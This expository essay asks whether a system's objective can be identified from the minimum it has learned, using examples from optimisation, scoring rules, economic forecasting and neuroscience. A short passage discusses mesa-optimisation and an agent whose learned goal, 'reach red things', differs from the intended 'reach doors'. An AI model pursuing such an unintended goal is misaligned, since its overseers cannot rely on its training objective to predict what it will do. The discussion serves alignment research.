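# Can a System's Objective Be Inferred from What It Has Learned? Objectives That Share a Minimum

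## Objectives, minima and what it means to identify an objective

In optimisation, an objective is a function that ranks a system's possible settings or behaviours by assigning each a number. It is called a loss if lower numbers are better and a reward if higher numbers are better. A minimiser is a setting at which a loss takes its lowest value. Engineers normally start with the objective and search for a minimiser. They choose a loss, such as a neural network's average error on a set of labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) until the loss stops falling.

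Scientists often observe a result and try to infer the objective behind it. A neuroscientist finds a circuit of nerve cells in a settled state and wants to know what the settling achieved. A researcher testing an AI system sees how it behaves and wants to know what goal, if any, lies behind the behaviour. Operations researchers call this backward problem inverse optimisation. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines it as the search for an objective, or for constraints, that would make observed decisions optimal or nearly so. Several objectives may fit this definition, and if a method returns just one of them, something other than the data determined which one.

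Economists have worried about this kind of difficulty since at least 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Lewbel (2018) recounts this example in *The Identification Zoo*, which sorts through more than two dozen senses of "identification" that share a core. Let φ be everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and let θ be the unknown quantity. Then θ is identifiable if φ, together with a model of how the data arise, determines θ uniquely. Sample size plays no part in this definition. A longer record of pig-iron prices and quantities would not have solved Wright's problem, but knowing what had shifted demand would have helped.

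Data often narrow θ to a set of possible values rather than a single one, in which case θ is partially identifiable. For objectives, this is the compatible set, which contains all the objectives that fit the observations equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this set precisely for reward functions. Let f be the process that turns an objective into data. If the true reward is R, the observer sees f(R), and the compatible set contains every R′ with f(R′) = f(R). The paper adds a second function, g, for whatever the observer wants to work out, such as the best course of action in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g. So whether a large compatible set is a problem depends on what the observer needs the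 answer for.

### Why a minimum does not settle the objective

The fact that a system's weights minimise a loss L does not imply that the system optimises L. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, discuss this inference in connection with the brain, where theorists try to explain changes in the strength of synapses (the connections between nerve cells) as steps down some loss. If a theorist shows that the observed strengths, W*, minimise L, it does not follow that L is the loss the circuit minimises.

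The proof starts from the assumption that L(W*) ≤ L(W) for every setting W. Any increasing function σ preserves order, so σ(L(W*)) ≤ σ(L(W)) for every W, which means that W* also minimises the new loss σ(L). There are infinitely many choices of σ, and if L is never negative, the resulting losses include L², √L and log(1 + L). Bredenberg and Savin also require σ to be differentiable. This proof does not need that condition, but they use it in a companion argument that the same alternatives remain possible even when the observer can watch the learning rule at work.

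The argument applies equally to brains and artificial networks. It is idealised, however, because it treats W* only as a minimiser and ignores how training reached it. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that real weights reflect the architecture and the dynamics of training as well as the task. An observer might therefore learn something about the objective from which of several equally good minima a network has reached. That would require a theory of how different losses affect which minimum training reaches, which is an instance of Lewbel's point that identification always requires a model.

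A relabelling of this kind is a monotone transformation, which changes the values of an objective but keeps their order. L and L² therefore rank every pair of settings alike, and they still share a minimiser when the system is restricted to a smaller range of settings. A critic could fairly object that the proof only shows that the same ranking can be written in different ways. If every compatible objective were a relabelling of L, "the system optimises L" would be slightly loose but essentially true, and the difference would rarely matter.

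### Objectives that rank differently

They are a small part of it. Take a system with two weights, w1 and w2, and two losses:

A = (w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²

B = (w1 − 1)² + 10(w2 − 1)²

Both are zero at (1, 1) and positive everywhere else, so an observer who finds the system resting at (1, 1) has no reason to favour either. But they rank some other settings differently. The setting (1, 2) has a value of 1 under A and 10 under B, while (3, 1) has a value of 4 under both. A therefore ranks (1, 2) as better than (3, 1) while B ranks it as worse, and no relabelling of the values turns A into B.

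Now suppose that a shortage forces the two weights to sum to 1, which puts (1, 1) out of reach. A system that minimises A, or any relabelling of A, moves to (0.5, 0.5), splitting the shortfall equally between the weights. B weights errors in w2 ten times as heavily as errors in w1, so under B most of the shortfall falls on w1. The minimum satisfies w1 − 1 = 10(w2 − 1), which with the constraint gives w1 = 1/11 and w2 = 10/11, or about (0.09, 0.91). In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, if f is the minimiser without the constraint and g is the minimiser with it, A and A² agree on both, and A and B agree only on f.

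The problem is worse when a limit makes objectives with different minima produce the same setting. Let C = (w1 − 2)² + (w2 − 2)², whose minimum lies at (2, 2), and suppose the system has so far operated under the limit w1 + w2 ≤ 2. The best available setting under C is then (1, 1), the permitted point nearest to (2, 2). An observer who does not vary the limit will see the same setting that A would have produced.

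| Loss | Present limit (w1 + w2 ≤ 2) | Limit removed | Weights must sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A² | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| C | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

There are therefore three kinds of rival to A. A² has the same ranking as A everywhere. B has the same minimum but a different ranking. C has a different minimum that coincides with A's under present conditions. The last column of the table shows that the shortage distinguishes B from A but not C from A, while lifting the limit distinguishes only C. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of the rival objective to choose the test that would reveal it.

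Objectives used to train real networks can also share a minimum. Bredenberg and Savin give a pair like A and B in their account of Wake-Sleep, an algorithm that trains a network both to encode sensory input and to generate it. One phase reduces a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, and the other phase reduces the same measure with the distributions swapped. Both versions reach their minimum when the distributions match, but they differ elsewhere because the measure is not symmetric. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) examines four losses that engineers use to train image classifiers: cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared error. In a simplified model of a large network trained to convergence, all four lead to equivalent features in the last layer on the training data. Examples of one class collapse to a single point, and the points for different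 classes are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. No one could tell from those features alone which of the four losses the engineers had used.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration for the grade of C. An agent is trained to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A reward for reaching a door and a reward for reaching something red then give identical scores to everything the agent does. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the best route depends on which reward is used. No amount of further training in the old mazes would have separated the two rewards.

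### Relabellings and risk

When outcomes depend on chance, even a relabelling that preserves their order can change which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example using utility, a number that represents how desirable an agent finds an outcome. A coin toss between outcomes worth 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble is better. If the best outcome is relabelled as 10 instead of 5, all four outcomes keep their order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and is better than the first.

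The same thing happens with A and A². If a system must choose between a certain loss of A = 3 and a coin toss between A = 0 and A = 5, it will take the toss if it minimises the average of A (2.5 against 3), but the certain loss if it minimises the average of A² (9 against 12.5). Choices between certain outcomes could never reveal this difference, because they depend only on how the outcomes are ranked, and A and A² rank them the same way.

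Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, turned this observation into a method of measurement. Suppose that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they like a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Such lotteries fix utility up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. They can't distinguish u from 4u + 1, but the two agree about every gamble. The method assumes that the person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1936 construction by Franz Alt that doesn't use lotteries, but theorists typically rely on choices under risk.

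In machine learning, a training loss is usually an average over examples. Applying a strictly increasing function to the whole average doesn't change its minimiser, but applying one to each example's error before averaging can. For a single target value, squared error and absolute error rank all predictions identically. For three targets of 0, 0 and 9, the single prediction that minimises average squared error is 3, the mean, while the one that minimises average absolute error is 0, the median.

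### How many objectives remain

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible settings and the objective ranks them without ties. There are 1,000! such rankings (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Learning which setting is best leaves the 999! rankings that put it first, a number with 2,565 digits. This cuts the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, which is about 10 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The full ranking takes about 8,529 bits. An observer who wanted to learn the rest by asking which of two settings is better would need at least 8,520 further comparisons in the worst case.

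The count treats all rankings as equally plausible, but most of the 999! are jumbles that no theorist would propose. Bredenberg and Savin judge an objective by how many phenomena it explains and by how simple it is, and a preference for simplicity rules out most of the jumbles. Two degenerate candidates fit any observation but explain nothing. One is the constant function, which is as simple as an objective can be, but every setting minimises it, so it gives no reason to expect one setting rather than another. The other is the objective of behaving exactly as the system was seen to behave, which Bredenberg and Savin call vacuous because it neither simplifies the observations nor predicts anything beyond them. However, simplicity and explanatory power do little to decide between A and B, or between doors and red things.

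In continuous settings, the compatible set is infinite-dimensional. If L has its minimum at W*, then W* remains a minimiser after adding any positive multiple of the second, fourth, sixth or any higher even power of the distance from W*, because each power is zero at W* and positive elsewhere. None of these powers is a linear combination of the others, so no finite list of coefficients can cover all the resulting objectives.

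Assuming a form for the objective sometimes makes it possible to identify, but even the simplest form can leave many candidates. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, study a decision-maker who minimises a linear objective, a weighted sum of quantities, within a region bounded by linear constraints. One of their examples is a patient with hypertension who records what she eats every day for months. For almost every choice of weights, the best decision is unique and lies at a corner of the region. The weights that make that corner optimal form a cone with the same dimension as the space of weights. More diary entries locate the corner more accurately, but they do not shrink the cone, because every entry is a noisy report of the same decision.

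Suppose x and y each range from 0 to 1, and a decision-maker minimizes the cost c1·x + c2·y. If it chooses the corner (0, 0), then neither c1 nor c2 is negative, which leaves a quarter of all possible directions for the weight vector (c1, c2). Seeing the same choice a thousand times doesn't narrow this further, but adding a constraint can. If x + y must be at least 1 and the decision-maker chooses (1, 0), then c1 is no greater than c2, which rules out half of the remaining directions. Observing its choices under more constraints of this kind, with different trade-off rates between x and y, would determine the ratio of the weights to any desired precision.

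Sufficiently varied choices can identify preferences completely. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, one pair of alternatives after another. If her pairs cover the alternatives well enough, any preferences that fit all his choices converge on his true ones as she offers more pairs. The main condition is what they call local strictness: whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives close to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This excludes broad regions of indifference. Some such exclusion is unavoidable, because if Bob were indifferent between all the alternatives, he could choose anything. Alice recovers only Bob's ranking of the alternatives; to learn more than the order, she would typically include lotteries among them.

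Alice has a great advantage because she chooses the questions. Someone who inherits a finished system and a record of its behaviour in one environment has much less to go on. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that, even assuming an AI system is competent and acts optimally, its past behaviour does not determine what it will do in a new environment, though it does limit the system to a range of possible actions.

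### Trained on, pursuing, describable as

People use "the system optimises L" to make three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. It can mean that engineers (or evolution) selected the system according to L. It can mean that the system represents L in some form and uses that representation to choose what to do. Or it can mean only that an observer predicts the system well by treating it as though it minimised L.

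Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the criterion a training algorithm uses to select among possible networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion the trained network itself uses, if it works by searching through options and picking the ones that score well. The behavioural objective is the reward function an observer would recover by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from everything the system does.

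A bottle cap is their example of a system that has only some of these objectives. A designer selected its shape to keep water in, and its behaviour fits that aim perfectly, but nothing inside the cap searches for ways to keep water in. They use humans as an admittedly rough analogy to show how the objectives can differ. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive fitness, and these brains pursue goals, but few people value the frequency of their own genes, and some decide to have no children.

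Engineers usually know an artificial network's training objective because they wrote it down, but that doesn't tell them which algorithm the network learned. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on the algorithm that training found. It describes networks trained to compute products in a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. These networks use the group's irreducible representations, the elementary pieces into which its matrix descriptions break down. The representations a network uses vary with the random numbers that start its training, so engineers have to inspect the network to identify them, even if they know the loss and know that training minimised it.

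*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both of the usual ways to identify a system's goals. Behavioural measures depend on the investigator's assumptions in formalising goals and agents, and probes of internal states depend on how those states are interpreted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches, judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as against the facts. Combining them makes sense because an agent with a wrong map may walk away from its goal while trying to reach it, and an observer who saw only its behaviour would infer the wrong goal.

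Describing a system as optimising L requires much less, and is enough for many purposes. The description has to predict the system's behaviour, ideally in conditions other than those that suggested it. Several descriptions may do this equally well, and Bredenberg and Savin conclude that it is best to consider the whole family of objectives that a learning process reduces. In their view, a theorist who commits to one member of the family is expressing a personal preference.

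## A forecaster: scoring rules that all reward the true probability

If a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, one day's weather can't show that the number was wrong. Statisticians grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If many rules lead to the same report, nobody can tell from the report which rule the forecaster faced.

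Two of these rules are especially common. Let p be the true probability of an event and q the forecast. The Brier score is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Both are losses, and their expected values are:

Brier: p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Log loss: −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Differentiating with respect to q gives:

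Brier: 2(q − p)

Log loss: (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

Each derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so each loss has a single minimum at q = p. The derivatives differ only in the factor that multiplies (q − p). This factor is always 2 for the Brier score, but for log loss it is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.99.

Away from their shared minimum, the two losses can rank forecasts differently. If the true probability is 0.1, a forecast of 0.001 raises the expected Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the perfect forecast, and a forecast of 0.3 raises it by 0.04, so 0.001 is better. Expected log loss rises by about 0.37 and 0.12 respectively, so 0.3 is better. The two losses are therefore related in the same way as A and B in the two-weight example. This matters in practice, since *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that different proper rules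 quite often rank real forecasts differently.

### One rule for every convex function

Any positive factor in front of (q − p) would have given the same minimum. The statistician Leonard Savage put this in general form in 1971. Take any strictly convex function φ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards throughout, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

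S(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q)

is a strictly proper loss. If φ is twice differentiable, the derivative of its expected value is φ″(q)(q − p). Choosing φ(q) = q² gives the Brier score, and φ(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives log loss.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the result with a picture of a strictly convex curve φ and its tangent at the reported probability q, treating scores as rewards. The tangent's height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it doesn't. Because the tangent is straight, its height at p is the expected reward when the true probability is p. The curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the highest tangent at p is the one drawn at p. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected reward by reporting p.

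Conversely, under mild technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function in this way, as Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007. Their theorem covers many kinds of outcome as well as yes-or-no events. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) states the theorem in terms of concave functions (convex functions turned upside down) and adds that the differentiable ones correspond one-to-one with scoring rules. So there are infinitely many strictly proper rules.

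*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) shows that any non-decreasing function that is finite between 0 and 1 can serve as the reward for the event happening, as long as it is paired with a suitable reward for the event not happening. Suppose a forecaster who reports q earns q if the event happens. That reward is highest when she reports 1. But if she earns q + ln(1 − q) when the event doesn't happen, her expected reward is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals the true probability p.

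The choice of rule determines how much weight the forecast's different users get. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds some threshold θ suffers from a bad forecast only if it falls on the wrong side of θ. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* describes every proper rule as a weighted mixture of elementary rules, one for each threshold, with weights given by φ″(θ). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1. A perfect forecast is best for every user, so we can't infer from it which users the rule was chosen to serve.

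This also applies to a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers normally train such models with log loss on the token that comes next. An ideal predictor, which gives every token its true probability in every context, would minimise log loss, the Brier score and every other strictly proper loss averaged over the same text. It would still be optimal if the engineers had counted some contexts ten times as heavily as others, so neither the loss nor the weighting can be inferred from its predictions.

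### Forecasts of a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as next year's inflation rate, without probabilities. Savage's formula works here too. Let y be the outcome and ŷ the forecast, and let φ be strictly convex on the range of possible outcomes. The loss φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(y − ŷ) is called a Bregman loss, and the derivative of its expected value is φ″(ŷ)(ŷ − E[Y]), where E[Y] is the mean of the outcome. The best forecast is therefore the mean for every such φ. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) prove this in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* and show that, under mild conditions, only Bregman losses make the mean the best forecast.

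Squared error is the familiar member of the family, but others penalize errors in one direction more than the other. If φ(y) = 2eʸ, the loss is 2 for forecasting 1 when the outcome is 0, but about 1.44 for forecasting 0 when the outcome is 1. A forecaster with this loss still reports the mean, so unbiased forecasts don't prove that errors in both directions are penalized equally.

Absolute error belongs to a different family of losses, for which the best forecast is the median. This family includes |ψ(ŷ) − ψ(y)| for any increasing function ψ, because relabelling outcomes without changing their order leaves the same outcome in the middle. An observer can tell the two families apart by looking at forecasts for skewed distributions, where the mean and median differ. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, point out that even squared and absolute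 error are indistinguishable if every distribution the forecaster faces is symmetric.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, consider smooth, convex losses on a bounded range. For any such loss, the losses that always give the same forecasts form a set that is negligible in a precise mathematical sense, so seeing that a forecaster always reports the mean rules out almost all losses in this class. The remaining set is still generally infinite-dimensional, and its members can differ a great deal in shape. A stronger assumption about the form of the loss can narrow the set to a single loss and its multiples. If outcomes can be any real number and the loss must be convex in the forecast everywhere, the only Bregman losses left are squared error and its multiples.

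### Forecasters that cannot report the truth

Some of the ways in which real forecasters fall short of the ideal reveal which loss they minimise, but lack of information doesn't do so by itself. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days and that a forecaster who knows nothing else must give the same number every day. The derivative of her average expected loss with respect to her forecast q is φ″(q)(q − 0.3), so 0.3 is her best answer under every strictly proper rule. She is still calibrated, meaning that events to which she gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. Mühlemann and Ziegel (2025) prove in *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* that a model is calibrated if and only if one setting of its parameters is optimal under every consistent loss. For probability forecasts, the consistent losses are the proper scoring rules.

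The tie can break when a model is too inflexible to be calibrated. Imagine a likely event with a true probability of 0.9 and an unlikely event with a true probability of 0.2, both equally common in the training data. The model has only one adjustable number, t. It must forecast t for the likely event and t/2 for the unlikely one, so it cannot get both right. The best t satisfies

φ″(t)(t − 0.9) + ½φ″(t/2)(t/2 − 0.2) = 0

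For the Brier score, φ″ is 2 everywhere and the solution is t = 0.80, which gives forecasts of 0.80 and 0.40. For log loss, the equation reduces to 2t² − 4.3t + 2.2 = 0. Its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.84, which gives forecasts of 0.84 and 0.42. Log loss leads to a larger error on the unlikely event because its factor 1/(q(1 − q)) is about 1.8 times as large at 0.84 as at 0.42.

An observer who knew the true probabilities and the constraint could therefore use the model's mistakes to tell which of the two losses it had trained on. But she could not conclude from t = 0.80 that the model had trained on the Brier score. Substituting 0.80 into the equation shows only that φ″ has the same value at 0.4 and 0.8, which is true of many other convex functions. Each further pair of events would give her another ratio between values of φ″. She would also need to know how often each event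 occurred in training. If the likely event had been 1.8 times as common as the unlikely one, the Brier score would have given t = 0.84 as well. The errors of a real language model may also depend on its loss in this way, but anyone trying to infer the loss from them would face both difficulties on a much larger scale.

Limiting the permitted answers can have a similar effect. Lieli and colleagues give the example of a stock analyst who must say buy, hold or sell instead of stating an expected return. A simpler case is a forecaster who must predict either 0 or 1 for an outcome that takes one of those values. With squared error, she predicts 1 when its probability exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.58 with the lopsided Bregman loss above, and falls to about 0.42 with φ(y) = 2e⁻ʸ, which is lopsided the other way. If the probability is 0.5, she therefore predicts 0 with the first lopsided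 loss and 1 with the second, although she would answer 0.5 with either if allowed. Enough experiments of this kind, with varied distributions, can identify a Bregman loss up to scale. They give no information about ψ in the median family, because at least one possible outcome is always a median, so the restriction never forces the forecaster away from a median.

### Recovering a loss from forecast errors

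Economists can seldom run such experiments. They usually have only past forecasts and outcomes, not the probabilities the forecaster had in mind. For decades they assumed that forecasters minimize squared error and tested whether forecasts were rational, meaning that they made the best use of the available information. Under that assumption, a rational forecaster's errors should average zero, so a persistent bias counts as evidence of irrationality. But the bias could equally come from a rational forecaster who considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other.

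*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) assumes a family of loss functions and looks for the one that would make the observed forecasts rational. In one version, the loss per unit of error is α when the forecast is too low and 1 − α when it is too high. For each unit the forecast is raised, the loss grows by 1 − α if the outcome is below the forecast and shrinks by α if the outcome is above it. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the outcome has probability α of falling below the forecast. So if outcomes fall below the forecasts three quarters of the time, the estimate of α is 0.75, and the loss per unit of error is three times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

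To use the method, the economist needs only some variables that the forecaster surely knew, such as last year's budget deficit. If the forecaster used that figure well, outcomes should fall below the forecasts with frequency α both after large deficits and after small ones. One variable is enough to estimate α, and with more the economist can test whether any value of α fits. Elliott and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Allowing for different penalties for forecasting too high and too low could significantly change whether the forecasts were judged rational. For some countries, their estimates implied that forecasting the deficit too low was up to three times as bad for the forecaster as forecasting it too high.

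*Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005) applied the method to forecasts that staff at the US central bank prepared between 1968 and 1998. The staff systematically forecast inflation too low until about 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman, and too high afterwards, by about half a percentage point. An earlier study by Christina and David Romer had found the forecasts unbiased because the two biases roughly cancelled over its sample.

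Capistrán Carmona assumed an asymmetric version of squared error. The estimates imply that, from Volcker's appointment onwards, forecasting inflation too low carried about four times the penalty of forecasting it too high by the same amount. Before then, it carried only a third of the penalty. If inflation is equally likely to be 2 or 4 per cent, ordinary squared error gives a forecast of 3 per cent, the later penalties give 3.6 per cent and the earlier ones give 2.5 per cent.

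This reading depends on assumptions about the bank as well as its loss. The Federal Reserve influences the inflation it forecasts, and Capistrán Carmona assumes it sets policy so that its forecast equals an unannounced, changing target. A bank that feared high inflation would then keep average inflation below the target, so its forecasts would be too high on average. The test of rationality also assumes that the staff knew their own past errors and the predictions in a survey of commercial forecasters. Under an asymmetric loss, the test does not reject rationality in either period.

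Mistaken beliefs could have produced some of the same errors. The oil and food price shocks of the 1970s might have repeatedly surprised a forecaster whose loss was symmetric. Capistrán Carmona argues that gradual learning does not easily explain how long the biases lasted or why they changed sign. But Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) show in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that standard rationality tests have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one whose loss is slightly asymmetric.

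### How much the assumed family contributes

A more recent objection applies even if the forecaster is perfectly rational. Lieli and colleagues argue that the 2005 method estimates α but gives little information about the shape of the loss, because the economist has chosen the family in advance. When α = 0.5, for example, the forecaster reports the median. Suppose the outcome is 1. Under absolute error, forecasts of 0 and 2 have the same loss. If the loss compares cubes, with ψ(y) = y³, the loss is seven times as large for a forecast of 2 as for a forecast of 0. If ψ(y) is the fourth root of y (for outcomes that are never negative), the loss is about five times as large for a forecast of 0 as for a forecast of 2. All three losses lead to the same forecasts, so the economist cannot tell from the forecaster's errors which is right.

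To show that this matters in practice, Lieli and colleagues re-estimated α from the IMF's forecasts of France's budget deficit for 1980 to 2000, using several choices of ψ. The estimates ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, with a standard error of 0.11, and none differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5 per cent level. An economist who assumed absolute error would find no significant asymmetry, yet the same record also fits losses that are strongly asymmetric in either direction. Lieli and colleagues conclude that we can safely infer from α only which quantile the forecaster reports, meaning the point below which a given share of the probability lies. Reading α as the relative loss from errors in each direction requires a reason to think that the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error, not on the level of the deficit. Grolmusz (2023), in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls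 the identification problem serious.

The figure of four for the Federal Reserve is open to the same doubt. It describes the bank's loss function if that function is an asymmetric squared error, but we can't tell from the forecasts alone whether it is. Patton and Timmermann partly solve this problem for economists who care mainly about rationality. They derive tests that work when the loss function is unknown, but these tests require stronger assumptions about the data.

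Lieli and Stinchcombe ask what an observer could learn about a forecaster's loss without assuming that it belongs to a particular family. They allow any continuous loss that is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other. They also assume that the forecaster chooses among the outcomes she considers possible, and that the observer sees the full probability distribution behind each forecast. The observer can then recover almost every loss, up to a scale factor, with rare exceptions that include the absolute-error family. The theorem guarantees this if the observer sees an endless variety of distributions, with different ranges of possible outcomes. If the loss has a known form with a few unknown parameters, seeing about as many suitably different distributions as there are parameters is generally enough.

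The condition that an observer can see the forecaster's distributions is demanding. It would be hard to meet for the Federal Reserve because, as the Dallas Fed notes, many researchers argue that its staff forecasts contain information that private forecasts don't fully reflect. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that an observer can still sometimes bound the loss when forecasters have private information. Suppose that storms come on 10 per cent of days and a forecaster warns of one on 40 per cent of days. If she warns whenever the probability is at least c, the days with warnings alone contribute at least 0.4c to the overall frequency of storms. That frequency is 0.1, so c can be no higher than 0.25. She will warn at such a low probability only if a missed storm is at least three times as bad for her as a false alarm. The observer can conclude this without seeing her weather data, but has to assume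 that her probabilities are accurate.

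## A brain circuit: learned synapses and the rule that changes them

An economist can assume that a forecaster minds some errors more than others, but the idea that a circuit of nerve cells has a loss is a hypothesis. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, propose that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for losses), which differ between brain areas and change as an animal develops. They acknowledge that many processes can be described as optimisation, since physicists often treat the laws of motion as minimising a quantity called the action. Their narrower claim is that the brain has mechanisms that adjust each neuron according to its contribution to a network's overall result, and others that determine which cost function each network gets.

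No instrument measures a cost function, so theorists usually guess one, work out how synapses should change to reduce it, and check whether real synapses match. Bredenberg and Savin call such models normative, to distinguish them from models that only summarise data or describe the biophysics. Theorists can check the model against the settled circuit, the changes that led to it, or both.

### Two descriptions of one ranking

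Hebbian plasticity, the best-known family of learning rules for synapses, strengthens a connection when the two neurons it joins are active together. Some forms of it extract the principal components of the input, the directions in which the input varies most. Marblestone and colleagues note that extracting these components minimises the error in reconstructing the input.

Suppose the activities of two input neurons, x1 and x2, vary independently around zero with variances of 4 and 1. An output neuron responds with y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. One theorist thinks that learning maximises the variance of y. Another thinks that it minimises the squared error in reconstructing the inputs from y as (w1·y, w2·y). If w1² + w2² = 1, this error simplifies to x1² + x2² − y², so its average is 5 minus the variance of y.

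| Weights | Length | Variance of y | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 16 | 37 |

For weights of length 1, the two theorists' objectives rank every setting the same way, so their disagreement is only verbal. Without that restriction, the rankings differ. In the last row, doubling the best weights quadruples the variance but makes the reconstruction far worse. Models of learning usually contain something that stops the weights from growing. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, discuss one such safeguard, Oja's rule, which adds a term −wy² to the Hebbian change xy. An experimenter who disabled the safeguard could tell the two objectives apart.

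### Edge detectors in the visual cortex

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. The pattern that best drives a cell is its receptive field, and theorists have long tried to explain why simple cells have the fields they do. Principal components do not explain them. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports that the principal components of natural image patches are not confined to one part of the patch, and that the vast majority do not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex.

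Olshausen and Field had more success with a different objective. They described each patch as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, and trained the patterns to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity across many coefficients. This is called sparse coding because it favours descriptions in which only a few patterns have large coefficients. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Almost all the patterns became small, oriented edge detectors at a range of scales.

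The penalties |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) on a coefficient x all gave qualitatively similar results, but they can rank the same descriptions differently. Under |x|, a description with coefficients (2, 0) and one with coefficients (1, 1) both have a total penalty of 2. Under log(1 + x²), the totals are 1.61 for (2, 0) and 1.39 for (1, 1), so (1, 1) is better. Under −exp(−x²), they are −1.02 and −0.74, so (2, 0) is better. We therefore can't tell from the edge detectors which penalty a circuit minimises, if it minimises any of them.

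Other objectives give similar results. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent components of the input, while infomax maximises the information that a network's output carries about its input. *A biologically plausible learning rule for the Infomax on recurrent neural networks* credits Bell and Sejnowski with showing that infomax, which is equivalent to independent component analysis when noise is small, extracts filters like those of simple cells from natural images. Models that start from measurements of synaptic plasticity, rather than from an objective, also produce similar receptive fields.

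Brito and Gerstner explain the coincidence by writing all these models in one form. Let x be the vector of inputs and w the vector of weights. The neuron's response is some function of w·x, and the change in the weights is x multiplied by some function of the response. Combining the two functions into one, f, gives

Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

In sparse coding, the curve in f comes from the neuron's response, and in independent component analysis it comes from the plasticity rule. In both cases, the rule moves the average of F(w·x) towards a maximum, where f is the derivative of F.

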